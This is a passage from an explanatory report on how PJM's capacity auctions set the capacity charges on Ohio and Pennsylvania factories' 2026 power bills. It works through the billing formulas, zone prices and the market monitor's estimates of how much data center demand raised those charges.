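# PJM capacity charges and the power bills of Rust Belt manufacturers in 2026

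## What was reported in July 2026, and what is a capacity charge?

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that factories in Ohio and Pennsylvania were paying much more for electricity, largely because of demand from AI data centers. *Big Tech data centers are driving up power bills*, by Laila Kearney, drew on US government energy data and interviews with nearly a dozen manufacturers and industry advocates. Kearney found that factory bills were rising faster than those of many homes and other businesses, and traced much of the increase to the capacity charge. At Belden Brick in Sugarcreek, Ohio, that charge had risen from $1,600 to $12,000 a month, according to the full article, which Inside Retail reprinted.

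According to the article, developers in the region served by the grid operator PJM Interconnection can build data centers faster than anyone can build the power plants to serve them. Demand therefore grows faster than supply, the price of capacity rises, and electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers. Manufacturers often bear an outsized share. Data center advocates told Reuters that power plant retirements and transmission bottlenecks had also raised costs, and that their industry's growth was bringing overdue investment in the grid.

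Interviews on this scale can show what happened to particular firms but not how typical those firms are, and companies with painful bills are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. For the wider pattern, Kearney used Energy Department figures on average industrial power prices, which rose roughly four times as fast in Ohio and Pennsylvania during 2025 as they did nationally. Those averages cover the whole price of power and don't show capacity charges separately.

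### PJM and the market for capacity

PJM runs the high-voltage grid and the wholesale electricity markets for about 67 million people. It began as a pool of utilities in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, hence the initials, and now covers the District of Columbia and 13 states in whole or in part, from New Jersey in the east to Illinois in the west and North Carolina in the south, with Ohio and Pennsylvania in between. It is the largest grid operator in the country by demand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *PJM's Electric Capacity Market* (2025). Utilities and retail suppliers buy power in PJM's markets and resell it to homes and businesses, including factories.

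Those suppliers have to pay for energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity customers use, measured in megawatt-hours. One megawatt-hour is the output of a one-megawatt generator running for an hour. Capacity is a power plant's commitment to be available when the grid needs it, regardless of how much the plant ends up running. A customer that can cut its use when the grid operator asks can sell the same commitment, which is called demand response.

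PJM's *Capacity Market (RPM)*, an introduction for the public, compares capacity to the parking lot of a shopping mall, which has enough spaces for Black Friday, though many stand empty for the rest of the year. A grid similarly needs enough capacity for the hours when demand peaks. In the week before the Reuters article appeared, extreme heat pushed demand in the PJM region to a record, and PJM asked some users to cut back to avoid rolling blackouts. The capacity charge therefore depends more on peak demand than on total consumption, and two factories that use the same amount of electricity in a year can owe quite different amounts.

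The usual reason for paying plants to stand ready is what economists call the "missing money" problem. Some plants run only at the highest peaks in demand, and the revenue from those few hours does not cover the fixed cost of building and maintaining them. If they earned money only from energy sales, their owners would close them or never build them, and the region would run short of power when demand peaked. Capacity payments are meant to fill the gap. Other parts of the country handle the problem differently. In many states a regulated utility plans and builds the plants it expects to need, while most of Texas relies on energy prices that can go high enough to attract investment. A separate capacity charge is therefore a feature of how PJM's market works, and a factory elsewhere may pay to keep plants ready without seeing a separate charge for it.

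In return for the payment, the owner of a plant with a capacity commitment must offer its power into the energy market throughout the year the commitment covers, and must supply power whenever PJM calls on it in an emergency, according to a PJM fact sheet on its markets (PJM, 2024). An owner whose plant fails to deliver in a system emergency owes PJM a significant penalty.

### How the auction sets a price

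PJM buys most of this capacity in its base auction, formally the Base Residual Auction. Each auction covers one delivery year, which runs from 1 June to 31 May.

PJM first sets a reliability requirement, which is its forecast of peak demand for the delivery year plus a reserve margin large enough that supply should fall short no more than about once in ten years. Plant owners then offer their capacity at a price. PJM counts each plant at its accredited capacity, which is lower than its full output to allow for breakdowns, fuel shortages and other failures when the system is at risk. The auction clears at the price that brings in enough supply to meet demand, and everyone who offered at or below that price receives it. Prices can differ between zones where transmission lines cannot carry enough power in from outside. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale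 power markets, has approved a temporary cap and floor on the price, and each of the last three auctions has cleared at the cap.

Factories do not take part in the auction as ordinary buyers. PJM draws up the demand curve from its own forecast, and the suppliers pay the resulting price for their expected share. A data center that PJM expects to be running by the delivery year adds to demand in the auction before it has drawn any power, even if it later opens late or not at all. Much of the argument over capacity charges is therefore about forecasts.

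PJM quotes the capacity price in dollars per megawatt-day, meaning the payment for keeping one megawatt of accredited capacity available for one day. The unit measures availability rather than electricity produced, so the owner of a plant that ran at one megawatt for a day would also earn the energy price on its 24 megawatt-hours. Over a year, one megawatt of capacity cost about $10,600 at the 2024/25 price of $28.92 and costs about $120,100 at the current price of $329.17. Some suppliers don't pay the auction price on all of their demand because they own plants or have bought capacity under separate contracts.

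### The parts of an industrial bill

An industrial customer in the region pays for energy, capacity, transmission (the high-voltage network that moves power across the region) and distribution (the local network that brings it to the factory). Some customers, such as Belden Brick, see capacity as a separate line on their bills. For others, the supplier includes it in a single price for power, which makes an increase in the capacity charge harder to recognize.

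Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, tracks the wholesale part of these costs. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) put the total for January to June 2026 at $114.50 per megawatt-hour. Energy made up 63.5 percent, transmission 17.4 percent and capacity 17.1 percent, and the rest was small charges for balancing and administering the grid. According to PJM, capacity was 8 percent of the total in 2023.

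These are averages for all customers, and they leave out distribution, which is a retail cost. The manufacturers, attorneys and energy experts whom Reuters interviewed put capacity at about 10 percent of a typical household's bill and up to about 30 percent of a manufacturer's. One likely reason is that large factories tend to take power at higher voltages and pay less per unit for local wires, so wholesale costs make up a larger share of their bills. The 30 percent figure is an upper bound from interviews, not an average.

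### Which auction set which bill

News accounts often conflate the auctions with the bills. Reuters described a jump from $28.92 in 2024 to "the current $329.17", an increase of 1,038 percent. The percentage is correct, but the price rose in two steps of very different size, a year apart.

| PJM announced the price | Delivery year in which customers pay it | Price per megawatt-day in most of PJM | One megawatt for the full year |
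|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2024 | June 2024 to May 2025 | $28.92 | about $10,600 |
| 30 July 2024 | June 2025 to May 2026 | $269.92 | about $98,500 |
| 22 July 2025 | June 2026 to May 2027 | $329.17 | about $120,100 |
| 17 December 2025 | June 2027 to May 2028 | $333.44 | about $122,000 |
| 14 July 2026 | June 2028 to May 2029 | $325.00 | about $118,600 |

PJM (2024) announced the $269.92 price on 30 July of that year, and suppliers began paying it on 1 June 2025. The price of $329.17, which PJM (2025) announced the following July, took effect on 1 June 2026. Of the total increase of $300.25, $241 came in 2025 and $59.25 in 2026, so four-fifths of it had already been in effect for a year when Reuters wrote about it.

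Kearney dated Belden Brick's 90 percent rise in electricity costs to 2025, and the article's state price figures end in December of that year. Both fall in the period when the capacity price was $269.92. The $329.17 price had been in effect for only five weeks when the article came out, so it could have contributed little to either, unless a supplier had already built it into a longer contract.

The wholesale cost of capacity rose similarly, from an average of $3.61 per megawatt-hour across PJM in 2024 to $13.09 in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026). Capacity cost more than transmission in every month from June through December 2025, the monitor noted in a presentation of its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

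The second step, by contrast, hardly shows in the regional average. The cost of capacity fell slightly, from $22.13 per megawatt-hour in May 2026 to $20.33 in June, even though the capacity price went up that month. Customers used more electricity in June, which spread a daily charge over more megawatt-hours. The price had also fallen in the Baltimore and Dominion zones, where the previous auction had cleared far above the rest of PJM. In Ohio and Pennsylvania, which lie outside those two zones, the auction price rose by 22 percent. When PJM announced the new price, it expected some customers' total bills to rise by 1.5 to 5 percent.

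The wholesale cost of capacity changes on 1 June, but many customers may not see the change in their bills until later. Suppliers pass the cost on under different contracts and tariffs, and state regulators oversee much of the detail.

The later auctions did not affect what factories were paying in 2026. PJM (2025) announced the $333.44 price in December for a delivery year that begins in June 2027. A week after the Reuters article, PJM (2026) announced $325 for the following year, so the 2.5 percent decrease will not affect bills before June 2028. The two auctions are easy to confuse because PJM valued the capacity in each at $16.4 billion. The Next Web's *AI data centres are driving up power bills*, a retelling of the Reuters article, added that data centers made up about 40 percent of the record $16.4 billion from the most recent auction. At the time, that was the December 2025 auction,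 so the figure describes charges that had not yet begun.

PJM normally holds each base auction three years ahead, which gives developers time to build. It fell behind while FERC considered new market rules, and it has been holding auctions at shorter intervals to catch up. The July 2024 auction came only ten months before its delivery year. Ten months is enough time for an owner to postpone closing an old plant, but hardly enough for a developer to plan and build a large new one, so customers started paying the higher price well before it could bring much new supply. PJM scheduled the next auction, for 2029/30, for December 2026. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported on 19 November that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to delay it until PJM had removed data centers from the forecast.

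### What is in dispute

Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, attributes 46.2 percent of all capacity charges from the last four auctions to data centers. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the consulting firm E3, makes a narrower estimate, attributing about half of the first jump in price to load growth, primarily from data centers. The shortage itself is disputed. PJM reports that its July 2026 auction left the region 6,831 megawatts below the reliability requirement, but critics doubt the ambitious data center plans behind Ohio's demand forecasts, according to Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills*. The market monitor wants data centers to buy their capacity in a separate auction, whereas PJM has proposed cutting power to large new users that bring no capacity of their own when the grid is under stress. Chilsen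 (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, points out that PJM's plan leaves much of the division of costs to the states.

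## How does an auction price become a charge on a factory's bill?

PJM bills a factory's electricity supplier for capacity, not the factory. The charge depends on the capacity price in the local zone, the factory's share of the previous summer's peak demand, and two multipliers that convert that share into an amount of accredited capacity. News reports usually give only the price, so the increase they report may differ from the increase on a factory's bill.

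### From the auction to the supplier

PJM divides its region into zones, most of which cover the territory of one utility or of several with the same owner. After the base auction, it holds smaller incremental auctions, where PJM can adjust its purchases as forecasts change and plant owners can replace capacity they can no longer deliver. A zone's final price for the delivery year is an average across the base and incremental auctions, weighted by how much capacity cleared in each, plus a premium where transmission lines limit imports (Bruno, 2026, *Overview of RPM Cost Allocation*).

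The later auctions usually have little effect on the final price. For 2026/27, the third incremental auction cleared at $164.70 per megawatt-day, about half the base price. But PJM bought only 285 megawatts in it, so the final price stayed close to the base price, at $329.08 in every zone, according to PJM's *2026/2027 RPM Third Incremental Auction Results* (2026). The retail supplier NRG also tells its customers in *PJM BRA Results 2025* (2025) that final rates tend to follow the base auction closely.

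PJM then divides the capacity it has bought among the zones in proportion to their forecast peaks. In Bruno's example, PJM has bought 140,000 megawatts for a forecast peak of 150,000. A zone with a forecast peak of 15,000 megawatts, a tenth of the total, pays for 14,000. Within each zone, the utility tells PJM each day how much of the peak belongs to each supplier's customers. A factory's share follows it to a new supplier, so it cannot avoid the charge by switching. PJM calculates each supplier's charge daily and bills suppliers weekly.

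Some suppliers are hedged against the auction price because they also own power plants. A supplier with an obligation of 100 megawatts at $200 per megawatt-day owes PJM $20,000 a day. If its plants sold 100 megawatts in the auction at that price, it also receives $20,000 a day. The two amounts cancel, leaving the supplier with the cost of its own plants. Whether the factory benefits depends on its contract. A utility that meets PJM's conditions can also leave the auction, for a minimum of five years, and arrange enough capacity for all its customers itself.

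### The formula

PJM (2026) sets out the calculation in section 7 of *Manual 18*, its rulebook for the capacity market, and brings in the price in section 9:

daily obligation = peak load contribution × zonal scaling factor × forecast pool requirement

capacity charge = daily obligation × final zonal price × number of days

The manual applies this calculation to a supplier. A supplier's load is the sum of its customers' peak load contributions, so the same calculation gives the cost of serving one factory.

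The *peak load contribution* is the factory's share of the regional summer peak, in megawatts. It counts only power drawn from the grid, so running its own generator during the peak hours lowers a factory's contribution.

The peak load contribution is based on last summer's peak, but PJM buys capacity for the peak it expects in the delivery year. The *zonal scaling factor* adjusts each customer's obligation to cover the growth between the two peaks and any capacity PJM bought beyond its requirement. The factor stays the same all year, and a value of 1.03 would add 3 percent to the obligation of every customer in the zone.

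The *forecast pool requirement* is the accredited capacity PJM needs for each megawatt of forecast peak demand. It can be less than 1 even though it includes a reserve margin, and the reasons for this significantly affect the size of the increase.

PJM also makes a small daily correction so that the shares a utility reports add up to the total for its area. This correction can shift the cost of a new data center to other customers. When a utility has forecast a large new load, PJM adds it to the area's total. Unless the utility assigns that load to a particular supplier, PJM spreads it across all the suppliers in the area. In a hypothetical example from Bruno, three suppliers have 40 megawatts each and the unassigned addition is 20 megawatts, so PJM counts each supplier at 46.7 megawatts. A factory whose supplier passed that on in full would pay a sixth more for capacity without having used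 any more power at the peak. The effect on a real factory would depend on the size of the new load and whether the utility assigns it to a particular supplier.

### How a utility works out a factory's share

Utilities in the region start from the five coincident peaks, meaning the hour of highest demand on each of the five highest-demand days between June and September. PJM publishes these hours after the summer, and the utility looks up how much power the factory was drawing in each. A plant's own busiest hour matters only if it is one of those five, so a factory that shuts at noon on hot weekdays could have a very small share.

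The method is older than the capacity market. A PJM subcommittee devised it in 1998 to split a regional peak among the zones, according to PJM's *Education Session on PLCs, NSPLs, and THEOs* (2013). A year later, a group working on retail competition adopted it to split each zone's peak among customers, and many states wrote it into their rules. PJM stopped using the five peaks internally in 2006, when it adopted its own forecasting model, and publishes them only for the utilities.

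The capacity charge that began in June 2026 is based on the five peaks of summer 2025. PJM had until the end of October to calculate each zone's peak, adjusted to normal weather, and each utility had until the end of December to divide that peak among its customers. The resulting shares apply from 1 June 2026 to 31 May 2027. A factory that closed a production line in the autumn of 2025 is therefore still paying a capacity charge based partly on that line's demand, and will be until almost two years after the peaks.

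The delay comes from having to divide the cost before the year starts. PJM commits to buying capacity in advance, when the previous summer is the most recent full peak season that can be measured. *Peak Load Contribution Calculation Methodology* (Reif, 2014) describes how PPL Electric Utilities in Pennsylvania keeps a customer's share fixed for the year, even if the customer's demand changes, except to correct errors, such as those caused by a faulty meter.

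PPL has used readings from interval meters, which record demand through the day, for every customer since 2011. It takes a customer's load in each of the five hours and adds the power lost on the way from the power plant. It then scales everyone's load so the total matches PPL's share of the regional peak, and averages the five results. One customer in Reif's example has loads averaging about 23.5 across the five hours but ends up with a share of 24.2, because loads were scaled up on four of the five days.

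Dayton Power & Light's *Peak Load Contributions* describes an Ohio method that produces much the same result in slightly more steps. The utility, now called AES Ohio, uses interval readings for customers that have the meters and estimates other customers' loads from a statistical sample. It scales the loads to match the zone's actual demand in each hour, then scales them again to the weather-adjusted peak. The document is inconsistent about which customers are assigned the gap between the estimates and the zone's actual demand. The step-by-step account spreads it over everyone, while the questions and answers at the end assign it only to customers without interval meters, which would spare most large factories.

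For a factory with an interval meter, the choice between these two methods should matter little. The timing of the weather adjustment can matter more. AEP Ohio, which serves central Ohio, applies the adjustment after it has calculated the peak load contribution, whereas other utilities include it in the calculation, according to AEP Energy's *Capacity Costs* (2019), a guide from a retail supplier. In June 2019 AEP Ohio's adjustment fell from 1.075 to 0.997, which cut the capacity charge by about 7 percent for a customer whose listed share had not changed. A company with plants in several zones can't compare the shares on its bills without checking for this difference. PJM's *THEO, PLC & NSPL Methodology Inventory* lists where to find each utility's method, though for some, including Duke Energy Ohio, a customer has to ask.

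Factories have a second peak figure, for transmission, which is easy to mistake for the first. The two utilities calculate this one differently. Dayton Power & Light uses the single highest hour in its zone, while PPL averages five peaks in its zone. Both utilities' transmission figures change in January, so a factory's bill can change twice a year even if its energy price per kilowatt-hour stays the same.

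A new factory has no demand from the previous summer to measure, so PPL sets a starting figure from the customer's estimate and the utility's view of how fast the load will grow. Reif warns that these estimates are often too high, because customers quote the full capacity of their equipment or assume an ambitious construction schedule, and that the resulting bills can look outrageous. Since the shares must add up to a fixed total, overestimating one customer's share makes the others' too low.

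### What 10 megawatts of peak demand costs

The example is a hypothetical factory with a peak load contribution of 10 megawatts in all three years, in a part of Ohio or Pennsylvania where the base price started at $28.92. For simplicity, the zonal scaling factor is 1. The forecast pool requirements are those PJM used in the three base auctions.

| Delivery year | Base price per megawatt-day | Forecast pool requirement | Factory's obligation | Charge for the year |
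|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 1.0894 | 10.89 MW | about $115,000 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 0.9387 | 9.39 MW | about $925,000 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 0.917 | 9.17 MW | about $1,102,000 |

The factory's capacity charge rises by 858 percent over the two years, to about 9.6 times its earlier level. The auction price rises by 1,038 percent, to about 11.4 times its earlier level, so the headline figure overstates the increase the factory pays.

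PJM's capacity requirement fell relative to the forecast peak in 2025/26 because PJM changed how it accredits plants. PJM first decides how much capacity it wants above the forecast peak, measured at plants' full output. That margin rose from 14.7 percent in 2024/25 to 17.8 percent in 2025/26 and 19.1 percent the year after. PJM then converts the total into accredited capacity. Until 2024/25 it deducted only the average breakdown rate, about 5 percent, so the requirement was 1.147 × 0.9498, or 1.0894 times the forecast peak. Since 2025/26 it has credited plants with what they are expected to contribute when the system is at risk. That averaged 79.69 percent of full output in the first year, which gives 1.178 × 0.7969, or 0.9387, according to PJM's *2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2024).

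Even with a requirement below 1, PJM therefore still seeks enough plant to meet the peak. It wants more plant than before but credits each plant with less capacity. One megawatt of accredited capacity, the unit in which PJM quotes the price, took about 1.05 megawatts of actual plant in 2024/25 and about 1.25 a year later. In the first price jump, the quoted price rose more than ninefold, while the price per megawatt of actual plant rose a little under eightfold, from about $27 to $215 a day.

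Customers who leave out the forecast pool requirement will miscalculate their capacity charge. *PJM Five Coincident Peaks (5CP) and Capacity Charges* (2026), a National Institutes of Health bulletin on its central utility plant, leaves it out and multiplies only the peak load contribution, the auction price and the number of days. For the factory in the example, this method would overstate the 2026/27 charge by about 9 percent and understate the 2024/25 charge by about 8 percent.

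Even 858 percent may overstate the increase, because a scaling factor of 1 is probably too low for 2024/25 and makes the starting charge too small. PJM bought well over its target that year, with a reserve margin of 20.4 percent against a target of 14.7 percent, and customers paid for the surplus through their scaling factors. The surplus had gone by 2026/27, for which PJM's *2026/2027 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) gives a margin of 18.9 percent, just short of the target.

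Totals for whole zones provide a check that needs no assumption about scaling. In the zone that covers FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities and a corner of western Pennsylvania, the final obligation fell from 14,838 megawatts in 2024/25 to 11,380 in 2026/27. At the final prices, the zone's daily capacity cost rose from about $438,000 to $3.74 million, 8.6 times as much. The same calculation for the Dayton zone gives 8.4. These multiples also reflect any change in the zones' own peaks, so they are not exact either. But if the peaks held roughly steady, the charge per megawatt of peak rose by roughly 750 percent. Belden Brick's monthly charge rose to 7.5 times its earlier level, also well below what the headline percentage would suggest.

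### Where each zone started

Many factories in the two states never paid $28.92, because the 2024/25 auction cleared higher in several zones with limited transmission. The final prices in PJM's *2024/2025 RPM Third Incremental Auction Results* (2024) differ by a factor of two between zones. By 2025/26 the base price was $269.92 throughout Ohio and Pennsylvania, according to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024). The table uses the same 10-megawatt factory and a scaling factor of 1, but with final prices. In 2026/27 the charge is about $1,101,000 in every row.

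| Utility | Base price, 2024/25 | Final price, 2024/25 | Charge for 10 MW, 2024/25 | Increase by 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEP Ohio, FirstEnergy's Ohio utilities, Dayton; Duquesne Light and West Penn Power in Pennsylvania | $28.92 | $29.50 | about $117,000 | 9.4 times |
| PPL, Met-Ed and Penelec in Pennsylvania | $49.49 | $50.22 | about $200,000 | 5.5 times |
| PECO, around Philadelphia | $53.60 | $56.56 | about $225,000 | 4.9 times |
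| Duke Energy Ohio, around Cincinnati | $96.24 | $57.93 | about $230,000 | 4.8 times |

The often-quoted 1,038 percent increase is therefore measured from a price that applied to most of Ohio and to western Pennsylvania. A factory in Philadelphia has had a much smaller percentage increase than one in Cleveland, mainly because it was already paying nearly twice as much. The dollar increases are closer, at about $984,000 a year for the Cleveland factory and about $877,000 for the Philadelphia one.

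The final price in Duke's zone is far below the base price because of a credit. PJM charges suppliers in a constrained zone the high local price for all their capacity, then credits them for the cheaper capacity that came from outside the zone. In Bruno's example, suppliers owe $2.8 million a day for 14,000 megawatts at $200 each. But 4,000 of those megawatts came from elsewhere at $150, so suppliers get back $50 on each, or $200,000, and pay $2.6 million. AEP Energy advises factories that pay for capacity as a separate item to check that their supplier passes on this credit. There was no credit in 2026/27 because every zone cleared at the same price.

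### What the supply contract changes

Up to this point the charge belongs to the supplier. How and when it reaches the factory depends on the contract.

Under a pass-through contract, the supplier bills capacity separately, using the formula above. The bill should show the peak load contribution in kilowatts, a price per kilowatt-day (about 33 cents in 2026/27), and the multipliers. The factory pays more as soon as the price rises in June, but it also keeps the savings if it has cut its use at peak hours. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier estimates the cost of capacity, adds a premium for the risk that the estimate is wrong, and includes both in a single price for power. AEP Energy recommended pass-through in 2019 to avoid that premium. The advice was reasonable when prices were low, but a factory that followed it and still had such a contract in June 2025 had to pay the full increase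 immediately.

A fixed price did not always protect the others. According to Soultanian (2025), in *PJM Capacity Auction 2026/27*, many suppliers passed on the 2025/26 increase to customers who thought their price already included capacity. The suppliers invoked "change of law" clauses, which let them reopen a price when a new law or market rule raises their costs. A higher auction price is not in itself a change of law, but federal regulators had approved PJM's new accreditation rules before the July 2024 auction, and suppliers could presumably point to those. The claim is plausible, but Soultanian, who helps run a consultancy that advises businesses on buying energy, gives no figure for how many suppliers did this or how many customers objected, so it is unclear how common the practice was in Ohio and Pennsylvania.

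A factory without a contract takes default service from its utility. For the largest customers in Pennsylvania, the default rate generally follows the hourly wholesale price of energy, and the utility adds a capacity charge based on each customer's peak load contribution. This works much like a pass-through contract. Ohio's utilities buy power for their default customers in their own auctions, where wholesale suppliers bid a single price covering both energy and capacity. The utility then converts the winning prices into rates for each class of customer. An Ohio factory on default service still pays for the rise in capacity prices, but the amount depends partly on what the bidders expected and on how the utility designs its rates.

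### Why capacity takes a bigger share of a factory's bill

AEP Energy's *Capacity Education* (2025) tells business customers that capacity may make up as much as a third of their total electricity costs, close to the upper figure Reuters was given for manufacturers. In 2019, AEP Energy put capacity at up to 16 percent of only the supply part of the bill. A factory's share can be two or three times a household's even if the factory doesn't pay a higher price for capacity.

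At 2026/27 prices, a megawatt of peak load contribution costs about $110,000 a year. If a customer with that peak load contribution averages half a megawatt over the year, it uses 4,380 megawatt-hours, and the charge comes to about $25 per megawatt-hour. If everything else on the bill costs $155 per megawatt-hour for a household and $60 for a factory, that $25 is 14 percent of the household's bill and 30 percent of the factory's. The $155 and $60 are round numbers chosen for illustration, and the household figure is higher to reflect higher delivery and account costs.

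How evenly the factory uses power matters just as much. A plant that draws a steady megawatt spreads the $110,000 over twice as many megawatt-hours, and capacity falls to about 17 percent of its bill. A plant running a single weekday shift, about 2,080 hours a year, would pay more than $50 per megawatt-hour for capacity if its shift covers the peak hours. Its delivery costs per megawatt-hour would also be higher, because utilities base much of large customers' delivery charges on peak demand.

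## Why did the capacity price rise elevenfold, and how much of that is due to data centers?

PJM's capacity price rose elevenfold because the region lost nearly all of its surplus capacity, and when supply is that tight, a small change in supply or demand changes the auction price a lot. Data centers were the largest cause. Monitoring Analytics, the market monitor, attributes about 64 percent of the capacity charges for 2025/26 and 45 percent of those for 2026/27 to data centers. Those two delivery years determine bills in 2026. Plant retirements and PJM's own rules also contributed heavily to the 2025/26 increase.

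The table shows the last seven base auctions, from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day in most of PJM | Capacity cleared | Reserve margin | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | 144,477 MW | 19.9% | $3.9 billion |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | 144,871 MW | 20.3% | $2.2 billion |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 147,479 MW | 20.4% | $2.2 billion |
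| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 135,684 MW | 18.5% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 134,205 MW | 18.9% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 134,478 MW | 14.9% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 138,318 MW | 14.7% | $16.4 billion |

The reserve margins include plants that some utilities supply for themselves. PJM's target was 20 percent in each of the last two auctions.

The capacity figures before and after 2025/26 are not comparable, because PJM's new accreditation method counts the same plants as fewer megawatts and because Dominion Energy's zone, which had left the auction in 2022/23 to arrange its own capacity, rejoined it. In the first jump, the price rose ninefold but the total value rose less than sevenfold, because several zones had already been paying more than $28.92.

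The starting price, $28.92 per megawatt-day, was also unusually low. The price was $164.77 in 2018/19 and averaged $116.30 across all auctions before 2025/26, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part F* (2025). The 2026/27 price is nearly three times that average. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator, cites Monitoring Analytics' estimate that the owner of a typical combined-cycle gas plant could save $149.32 per megawatt-day in 2025 by closing it. The starting price covered about a fifth of that, so owners depended on energy sales for the rest. Some increase was likely once the surplus shrank, even without data centers.

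### How offers meet the demand curve

PJM accepts the offers from cheapest to most expensive until they meet its demand curve. Electricity suppliers in PJM must pay for their share of the requirement whatever it costs, so they cannot buy less as the price rises, as ordinary buyers would. Most of their customers have little reason to cut back when capacity is scarce, because their bills do not reflect the scarcity. PJM therefore uses the curve as a substitute for what customers would be willing to pay for reliability.

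Three points define the curve for 2028/29, as Lahvis and colleagues describe it. The price is at its maximum when supply is at or below 99 percent of the reliability requirement. It falls to half the maximum at 101.5 percent and to zero at 106 percent. The corresponding points on the 2025/26 curve were 98.9, 101.6 and 106.8 percent. Since 2026/27, the temporary price cap has cut off the top of the curve.

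Suppose the requirement is 100,000 megawatts, the maximum price is $400 and plant owners offer 101,500 megawatts, all at low prices. The auction clears at $200. PJM then adds new data centers to its forecast, which raises the requirement by 1,000 megawatts. Owners have nothing more to offer, so supply falls from 101.5 percent of the requirement to about 100.5 percent, and the price rises to about $280.

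Demand has grown by 1 percent and the price by 40 percent. The region's annual bill goes from $7.4 billion to $10.4 billion, although PJM has bought the same plants. The new data centers' share of that bill is about $100 million, so other customers pay nearly all of the $3 billion increase.

The first jump in the actual price followed the same pattern. PJM cleared 8,087 megawatts more than it needed for 2024/25 and only 871 more for 2025/26, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024). The price rose ninefold while the surplus fell by an amount equal to about 5 percent of the requirement. Monitoring Analytics cautions that the change in accreditation makes the drop in surplus look larger than it was.

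Unsold offers of generation and demand response also fell, from about 8,530 megawatts in the 2024/25 auction to about 1,020 in the 2025/26 auction. When PJM has bought almost everything on offer, the price climbs the steep part of the demand curve.

### The market monitor's reruns

Monitoring Analytics has access to plant owners' actual offers. To estimate the effect of data centers, it removes their demand from PJM's peak forecast, reruns the auction with everything else unchanged, and compares the total value with that of the real auction. Utility Dive, a trade news site, has reported the monitor's published results.

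| Delivery year | Actual total | Attributed to data centers | Share | All data center demand in the forecast | New data centers and growth at existing ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 64% | 7,927 MW | 4,654 MW |
| 2026/27 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% | 11,993 MW | 7,892 MW |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% | 17,071 MW | 13,018 MW |
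| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% | 21,470 MW | 16,436 MW |
| All four | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | 46.2% | | |

Data centers would be responsible for roughly half a million dollars of the hypothetical 10-megawatt factory's 2026/27 charge if their share of it matched their share of charges across the region.

Data centers raised customers' costs mostly by raising the price of capacity that PJM would have bought anyway. Lahvis and colleagues point out that including data centers increased the total value of the 2026/27 auction by 82.1 percent but the amount of capacity cleared by only 0.7 percent. For 2025/26, the increases were 174.3 percent and 1.7 percent.

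The same studies have produced different headline figures. For 2026/27, the $7.3 billion attributed to data centers is an 82 percent increase over the total without them and 45 percent of the actual total. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) put the share at 49 percent for the first three auctions. Utility Dive also reported 45 percent for those three, counting only forecast demand above what existing data centers already used.

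A headline in the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) puts the cost of unbuilt data centers at $47 billion over three years. That figure is the value of all the capacity in the three auctions, about twice what the monitor attributes to data centers.

None of these sums is exactly what other customers pay, because some suppliers are hedged against the auction price and data centers pay part of the total themselves, in proportion to their peak demand.

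### What the reruns measure

The monitor removes every data center from the forecast, including those that have been running for years. Its results therefore show how much data centers add to the whole charge, not how much of the increase since 2024/25 they caused. Data centers were already part of demand in 2024/25, when capacity was cheap.

The reruns also imply that capacity would have become more expensive without data centers. Dividing the total cost without data centers by the capacity cleared gives an average price of about $110 per megawatt-day for 2025/26 and about $182 for 2026/27. The actual average for 2024/25, including the zones that paid more than $28.92, was about $41. The comparison is rough because a rule change after 2024/25 altered the units of accredited capacity, but other causes clearly contributed to the increase.

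Attributing the cost to particular data centers is harder. For 2027/28, the monitor traced about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion to data centers that did not yet exist. Existing data centers also contributed to the shortage, but PJM was 6,517 megawatts short of its requirement in that auction, so removing only their roughly 4,000 megawatts of demand would have left the price at the cap.

Removing 4,000 megawatts of factories would have had just as little effect on the price, because a megawatt of peak demand counts the same in the auction whoever uses it. The case for singling out data centers is that they account for nearly all of the expected growth. PJM expected its peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with about 30 of those coming from data centers, according to a letter from its board that Lahvis and colleagues quote.

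The monitor also holds the offers fixed in its reruns. This is reasonable for one auction, since few owners can build or close a plant in response to a price they have only just learned. It is less reasonable over several years, because if prices had stayed low, more owners would probably have retired old plants, and the lost supply would have pushed the price back up. The reruns may therefore overstate how much customers would have saved over four years without data centers in the region. The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, says its auction studies are estimates that are right in direction and order of magnitude, not forecasts.

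The data center share falls from 64 to 38 percent across the four auctions even though data center demand in the forecast nearly triples. The price cap explains most of this decline, because additional data centers cannot raise the price once it reaches the cap. The price floor, at about $175, probably matters too, because it limits how far the price can fall when the monitor removes data centers from its calculation. Without the cap, according to the monitor's figures in Lahvis and colleagues, data centers would have raised the value of the 2026/27 auction by 278 percent and that of the next by 283 percent. Their share would then have been about 74 percent in both auctions, so the falling share does not show that data centers matter less.

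### Rule changes and missing supply in the first jump

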